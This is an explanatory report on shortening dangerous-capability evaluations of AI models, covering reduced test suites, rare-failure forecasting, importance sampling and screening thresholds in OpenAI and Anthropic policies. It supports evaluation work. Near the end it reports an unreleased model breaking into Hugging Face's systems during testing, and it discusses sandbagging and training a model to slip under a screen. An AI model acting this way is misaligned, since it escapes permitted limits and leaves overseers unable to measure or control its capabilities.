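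The share of fault-revealing tests that a reduced suite keeps can differ a lot from the share of faults it detects. If an engineer keeps a random half of the tests, they keep half of the fault-revealing ones on average. The reduced suite then has a 50% chance of detecting a fault that only one test reveals, and a 97% chance of detecting a fault that five tests reveal.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on how much fault detection is lost when tests are removed. According to *Minimal TestCase Generation for Object-Oriented Software with State Charts* (2012), Wong and colleagues removed tests while keeping *coverage* constant, meaning that the remaining tests still exercised the same parts of the program. They found little or no loss. Rothermel and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a significant loss, as did Jones and Harrold. Differences in how redundant the original suites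 were may explain some of the conflict. In *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025), every method tested, including random removal, caught more faults when the original suite was more redundant.

For AI evaluation, this means covering every category isn't enough. A reduced suite may include some items on chemical weapons and still lack the one the model fails. Software researchers also tend to make smaller cuts than AI researchers do. *ATM* (2022) tested suites cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their size, partly because engineers in industry said they wanted to keep most of their ability to find faults. Many methods for shortening AI benchmarks keep 10% of the items or less.

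An AI evaluator could also calculate a fault detection rate by taking past models that failed somewhere on the full suite and counting how many the reduced suite would have caught. Methods that drop items nearly every past model passed may do badly on this check.

A good result would still cover only known failures. *Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its method's short suites caught all known faults, while those from two rival methods missed some. The paper notes that this doesn't guarantee they will catch future faults, so it also measures how many small, deliberately planted faults each suite catches.

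### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

1. Take *m* prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts, and measure each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
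2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Rank the prompts by score. The highest of 1,000 stands for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest for the riskiest 1 in 100, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of these shares.
5. Extend the line to 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of deployment prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

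Suppose the tenth riskiest of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here one half. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. If the evaluator asked each of the 1,000 prompts once, they would almost certainly see no failure, yet the method predicts that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that fails a tenth of the time.

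The method can also forecast the chance of at least one failure in the deployment. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method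 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from token probabilities, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. With this measure, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

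### When the line doesn't continue

The forecast assumes that the scores keep following the same straight line far beyond the evaluated prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect this for many distributions, but not all. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the evaluation set must also contain the kinds of prompts that are riskiest in deployment. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the line would describe only the safer prompts. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten of the dangerous kind.

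They tested the method on 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's answer began with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. However, these forecasts used only 44 prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues had used at least 100. With so few prompts, the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample, which is too large a share to represent the tail well.

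Larger samples gave a different result. With 5,000 evaluated prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the forecast was too high on average for four of five scores, including answer length and toxicity. For an offensive-word score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the method errs on the safe side, and can't correct it with a fixed margin.

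Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can work from the common prompts alone if those prompts carry little information about the rare ones. They propose training the model so that its risks follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training also changes the model, so any earlier evaluation would need to be repeated.

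Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts, but they estimated the probability of getting any harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and report that the predictions were accurate. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and nearly every original request must have had versions in both groups, since they split the rewordings at random.

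### Looking for failures on purpose

An evaluator can also choose the items most likely to cause a failure, which finds more failures but makes the raw failure rate meaningless. Suppose that past results mark 50 of 1,000 items as risky. The evaluator runs all 50 and a random 50 of the other 950, and sees ten failures, all on risky items. The raw rate is 10%. But the risky items make up only 5% of the suite, so the estimate for the full suite is

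> 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1%

This *reweighting* works because the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. The 50 clean results on ordinary items are still consistent with a failure rate of up to almost 6% among those items, and running more risky items would not lower that limit. If the evaluator had run only risky items, they would have no estimate for the ordinary ones.

Automated searches for harmful prompts have the same limitation. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss common ones if it tries the wrong prompts. A successful search shows that a failure is possible, which is enough for some safety decisions, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

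The same reweighting can be applied to a model's answers to a single prompt, where statisticians call it *importance sampling*. The evaluator alters the model so that it fails more often, samples answers from the altered version, and multiplies each failure by

> (probability of this answer from the original model)/(probability from the altered model)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model would contain the harmful answer, so the estimated failure rate would be 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

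Angell and colleagues altered their models' internal activations by adding a pattern linked to harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures because each direct estimate came from 10,000 answers. A 1-in-10,000 failure has a 37% chance of not appearing in that many answers, and the researchers excluded requests with no observed failure from the comparison.

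Importance sampling can also go badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the failure can happen in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model fails in the first way 20% of the time but in the second only once in a million attempts. Nearly every run of 500 samples will give an estimate of about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. About one run in 2,000 will include the second way, with a weight of 50, and give an estimate of about 10%. The method is unbiased because the average over all runs is correct, but an evaluator who does one run will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

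In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by training the altered model to fail more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, such as the appearance of certain tokens, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, about one estimate in 20 was still off by more than a factor of 16. Their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the observed weights can't show whether the altered model misses some of the ways the original can fail.

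Liu and colleagues use the original model rather than an altered one. Their method pauses the model partway through many answers, copies the answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' statistical weights to match. On a story prompt with a 1-in-80,000 chance of a toxic result, the best versions needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. A version that grouped the partial answers at random needed more than five times as many.

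Liu and colleagues' method helps most when the definition of a failure changes after the test. When they lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, the true failure rate rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method, reusing samples aimed at the original failures, estimated 12 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues' average estimates were within about 2% of the true rate when the model's internal activations guided the copying.

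All three methods estimate how often a failure follows a given prompt, so the evaluator still has to include the right prompts. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often randomly drawn inputs make a very small model produce a particular token, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs often found none that triggered the rarest tokens, and so estimated zero. A method that used the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but the activation-based method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as an evaluator trying to rule out a catastrophic failure might want to do.

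## Using a short test to decide when the full one is needed

A reduced suite that is too imprecise to replace the full suite may still work as a *screening test* for deciding which models need the full one. Only models that score at or above a set *alert level* go on to the full suite. The screen's estimates can be several points off, as long as most of its mistakes are false alarms. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary full run, but a *miss* leaves a model that is over the threshold without further testing.

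### Setting the alert level

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 50% of a full suite of 1,000 hacking tasks. The screen is a random sample of about 135 of those tasks. Its error roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. With an alert level of 50%, the screen would miss half of the models that are exactly at the threshold. To miss only 5% of them, the evaluator lowers the alert level by 1.645 standard deviations:

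> 50 − 1.645 × 4 = 43.4%

These are the chances that a model goes on to the full suite:

| Full-suite score | Alert level 50% | Alert level 43.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 45% | 11% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 55% | 89% | 99.8% |

The 5% miss rate is the worst case, because the screen is more likely to catch models further above the threshold. But the lower alert level means more full runs for models scoring in the forties.

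Suppose the developer screens 20 versions of a model in a year, with a new random sample each time. Ten of them would score 30% on the full suite, five 40%, three 45% and two 55%. With the alert level at 43.4%, about five versions go on to the full suite, and three of those runs are unnecessary. The 20 screens use as many attempts as 2.7 full runs, so the year's testing uses fewer attempts than eight full runs, instead of 20. Raising the alert level to 50% sends only about two versions to the full suite, but it increases the chance of missing at least one of the two versions over the threshold from 0.4% to 20%.

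### When the screen's scores are too low

The calculation assumes that the screen's scores are right on average. If they are 3 points too low, the screen misses 19% of models at the threshold instead of 5%. It misses 35% if they are 5 points too low and 80% if they are 10 points too low. A regression that predicts the scores of much stronger models can realistically be off by 10 points or more, and a tight token budget can cause errors that large too.

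A larger screen can make this worse. With about 385 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 2 points and the same formula gives an alert level of 46.7%. If the scores are still 5 points too low, the larger screen misses 80% of models at the threshold, compared with 35% for the smaller one. The smaller screen misses fewer because its wider margin for random error also offsets some of the bias.

The evaluator should therefore also subtract the largest plausible bias from the alert level. Allowing for a bias of 5 points lowers the level to 38.4%. If there is no bias, 65% of models that would score 40% on the full test get an unnecessary full run, up from 20%.

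### How OpenAI and Anthropic use screens

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes this kind of screening. Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, called *scalable evaluations*, on every covered model. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and may recommend no further action if the scores are below the thresholds. It can also request a *deep dive*, such as expert testing, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

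OpenAI wants these tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of models over the threshold that the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold. Lowering the alert level raises recall but reduces precision. In the 20-version example, going from the higher alert level to the lower one raises recall from 89% to 99.8% and reduces precision from 84% to about 40%. The framework doesn't set a target for either measure.

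To avoid scores that are too low, OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but can't establish that it has. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

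Anthropic used a different trigger from May 2025 to February 2026, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A preliminary assessment compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two changes called for a new one:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as they would from at least four times the training compute.
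- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no good measure of their effect.

The policy required no further testing for models below both limits. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one, instead of with the previous release, prevents small updates from adding up unnoticed. If each update is a 1.5-fold increase, the fourth brings the total increase to 5.1-fold and triggers the full assessment, whereas comparing each model with the previous release would never trigger it.

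Anthropic no longer uses this rule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The trigger is now a judgement instead of a factor of four, and it no longer leads to a fixed set of tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

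In 2026, OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two thresholds, and paused work on the model. After more evaluations, it concluded on September 1 that Astra had become the first model to reach that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

A failure in the same period shows the harm a miss can do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so using it only where needed saves money, but the estimate of a model's abilities used to decide this has to err on the high side. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement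 learning on all its most capable models, and said in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

### Updates and smaller versions

Developers release many models that differ only slightly from earlier ones, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate rules for models similar to ones already assessed. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the code's safety chapter, lists "similarly safe or safer models" as a step in risk assessment.

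OpenAI has a comparable rule for models that it has *distilled* (trained to imitate a parent model), *quantized* (stored at lower numerical precision) or fine-tuned. If the parent model didn't cross the "High" threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

The argument for this is strongest for quantized models and for distilled ones that are smaller than the parent, since neither process usually adds capability. It is weaker for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can add a skill or bring out one that the parent didn't normally show. Its strength also depends on how far below the threshold the parent was. A developer who doesn't test the new model is unlikely to find a reason to believe it has improved, so the rule works only if every version is given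 at least a short test.

That test has to be large enough to show that the models are similar. Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show this. Suppose a new model is 10 points stronger than its parent and the two disagree on 20% of items. With 50 shared items, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance about 63% of the time.

The evaluator should decide on the largest acceptable increase, say 5 points, and check that the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below it. If the two models are equally strong and disagree on 10% of items, about 250 items give an 80% chance of passing this check at 95% confidence.

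### How much time the full evaluation needs

A short test is of little use if nobody has time to run the full suite when it triggers. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's code gives 20 business days as a guide to adequate time for evaluators, but outside testers often get only a few days.

Charnock and colleagues point out that giving evaluators more time makes them less likely to overlook a dangerous capability or to report one that isn't there. It also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

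The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months (Anthropic, 2026). One round finished three days late because staff were still improving elicitation, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A quick screen between full evaluations can make a longer interval safer.

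### Checking a screen before relying on it

The evaluator should set the tolerated miss rate before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen them can always find an alert level that would have caught every past model.

The next step is to use finished evaluations to compare the score the screen would have given each past model with the model's full-suite score. These models should have played no part in building the screen. Counting misses alone rarely works, because few past models have crossed the threshold. If ten have and the screen catches all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% would require 59 such models with no misses.

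The size of the errors is more informative, since errors from models below the threshold can be used too. But the estimate is still rough. If the errors of 20 models have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 3.0 to 5.8. At 5.8, an alert level of 43.4% would miss 13% of models at the threshold. Using 5.8 in the formula lowers the alert level to about 40%.

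A replay on models that resemble the source models won't reveal the bias that appears with stronger ones. So the evaluator also needs to test the screen on models released after those used to build it, and check whether its scores are too high or too low on average. The estimation gap isn't enough because it doesn't show the direction of the error.

Evaluators should then run the screen alongside the full suite for the next few models, as in the shadow mode AISI suggests for its early-stopping tool. Running the two separately also removes the random variation that their scores share in a replay.

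Once the screen is in use, if only models above the alert level take the full suite, the evaluator will discover every false alarm but no misses. Estimates of the screen's accuracy will also be wrong. Among models that would score 45% on the full suite, those that reach an alert level of 43.4% average 47.3% on the screen. An unbiased screen therefore appears to score models 2.3 points too high, which could hide a real bias in the other direction. Running the full suite on a random share of the models below the alert level, perhaps one in five, solves both problems.

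A published screening result should include its margin of error and list what the evaluator cut. For example, it could read "estimated full-suite score 38%, 95% interval 30% to 46%, from 135 of 1,000 tasks, one attempt each, at most 5 million tokens per attempt, no transcripts read." A reader who sees only "below the alert level" can't tell whether a low token budget might explain the result.

### How a screen goes out of date

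A screen that worked last year may not work now, and the consequences depend on what kind of trigger it has.

When the short test is saturated, meaning that most models pass nearly every item, a screen with a fixed alert level sends all of those models to the full suite, which is safe but saves no testing. A screen based on improvement over an earlier model has the opposite problem and sends too few. If the earlier model passed 48 of 50 items, a new one can gain at most two, however much stronger it is.

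Under its old policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model could automate an entry-level AI researcher's job by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This screen saturates once models can do such tasks, because success on them is weak evidence that a model can do the harder job. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out this capability was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By then it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying on those assessments alone.

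A small public test set is easy to memorise, and each leaked item shifts its score more than it would shift a larger suite's. Suppose ten items leak into the training data, and the model passes all ten when it would otherwise have passed five. Its score rises by 10 points on a 50-item screen but by only half a point on a 1,000-item suite. The higher score causes a false alarm in a test of dangerous skills, and can hide a problem in a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

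**Training towards the screen.** A developer can train a model to refuse or fail the items in a hacking screen, so that it scores below the alert level but can still solve similar tasks. The model may also underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework addresses sandbagging through elicitation that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Drawing new items from a private pool for each screen reduces the effect of both leaked items and targeted training.

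A better scaffold can take an unchanged model over the threshold months after it passed the screen. Anthropic's six-month rule allowed for this by counting improvements in elicitation as well as in training.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when one of those conditions fails. A screening result might expire after six months, when a new scaffold comes out, or when the developer fine-tunes the model. They also recommend combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. For a screen, this means repeating the full suite on a schedule, even if no model has reached the alert level.

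### Whether the screen becomes the whole evaluation

The main worry about screening is that a company under pressure to release will stop after the short test. OpenAI's framework allows this, since the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a deep dive is needed. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, predicted that the rigorous tests would be run less often than the short ones. Anthropic's rushed evaluations show that time pressure can affect even full assessments, so a company with a quicker option may well be tempted to use it.

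In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, so testing has to keep up. It says expert-led deep dives will continue alongside the automated tests. If a developer releases a new version every month and a full evaluation takes 20 business days, most versions will realistically get either a short screen or no test at all. A full suite run every six months detects a newly dangerous model three months late on average, while a monthly screen could flag it after about two weeks.

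Testing more often reduces the effect of random error but not of bias. Suppose three successive versions are exactly at the threshold and each is tested on a new random sample. A screen with a 5% miss rate has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing all three. If the screen's scores are 10 points too low, the chance of missing all three is about one in two.

The case for screening is therefore good when a high score automatically triggers the full suite, but much weaker when managers can decide whether to run it after seeing the score. A default for unfinished evaluations also helps. Anthropic's old policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. If a developer applies the same rule to any model that reaches the alert level, it can't avoid extra safeguards by skipping the full suite.
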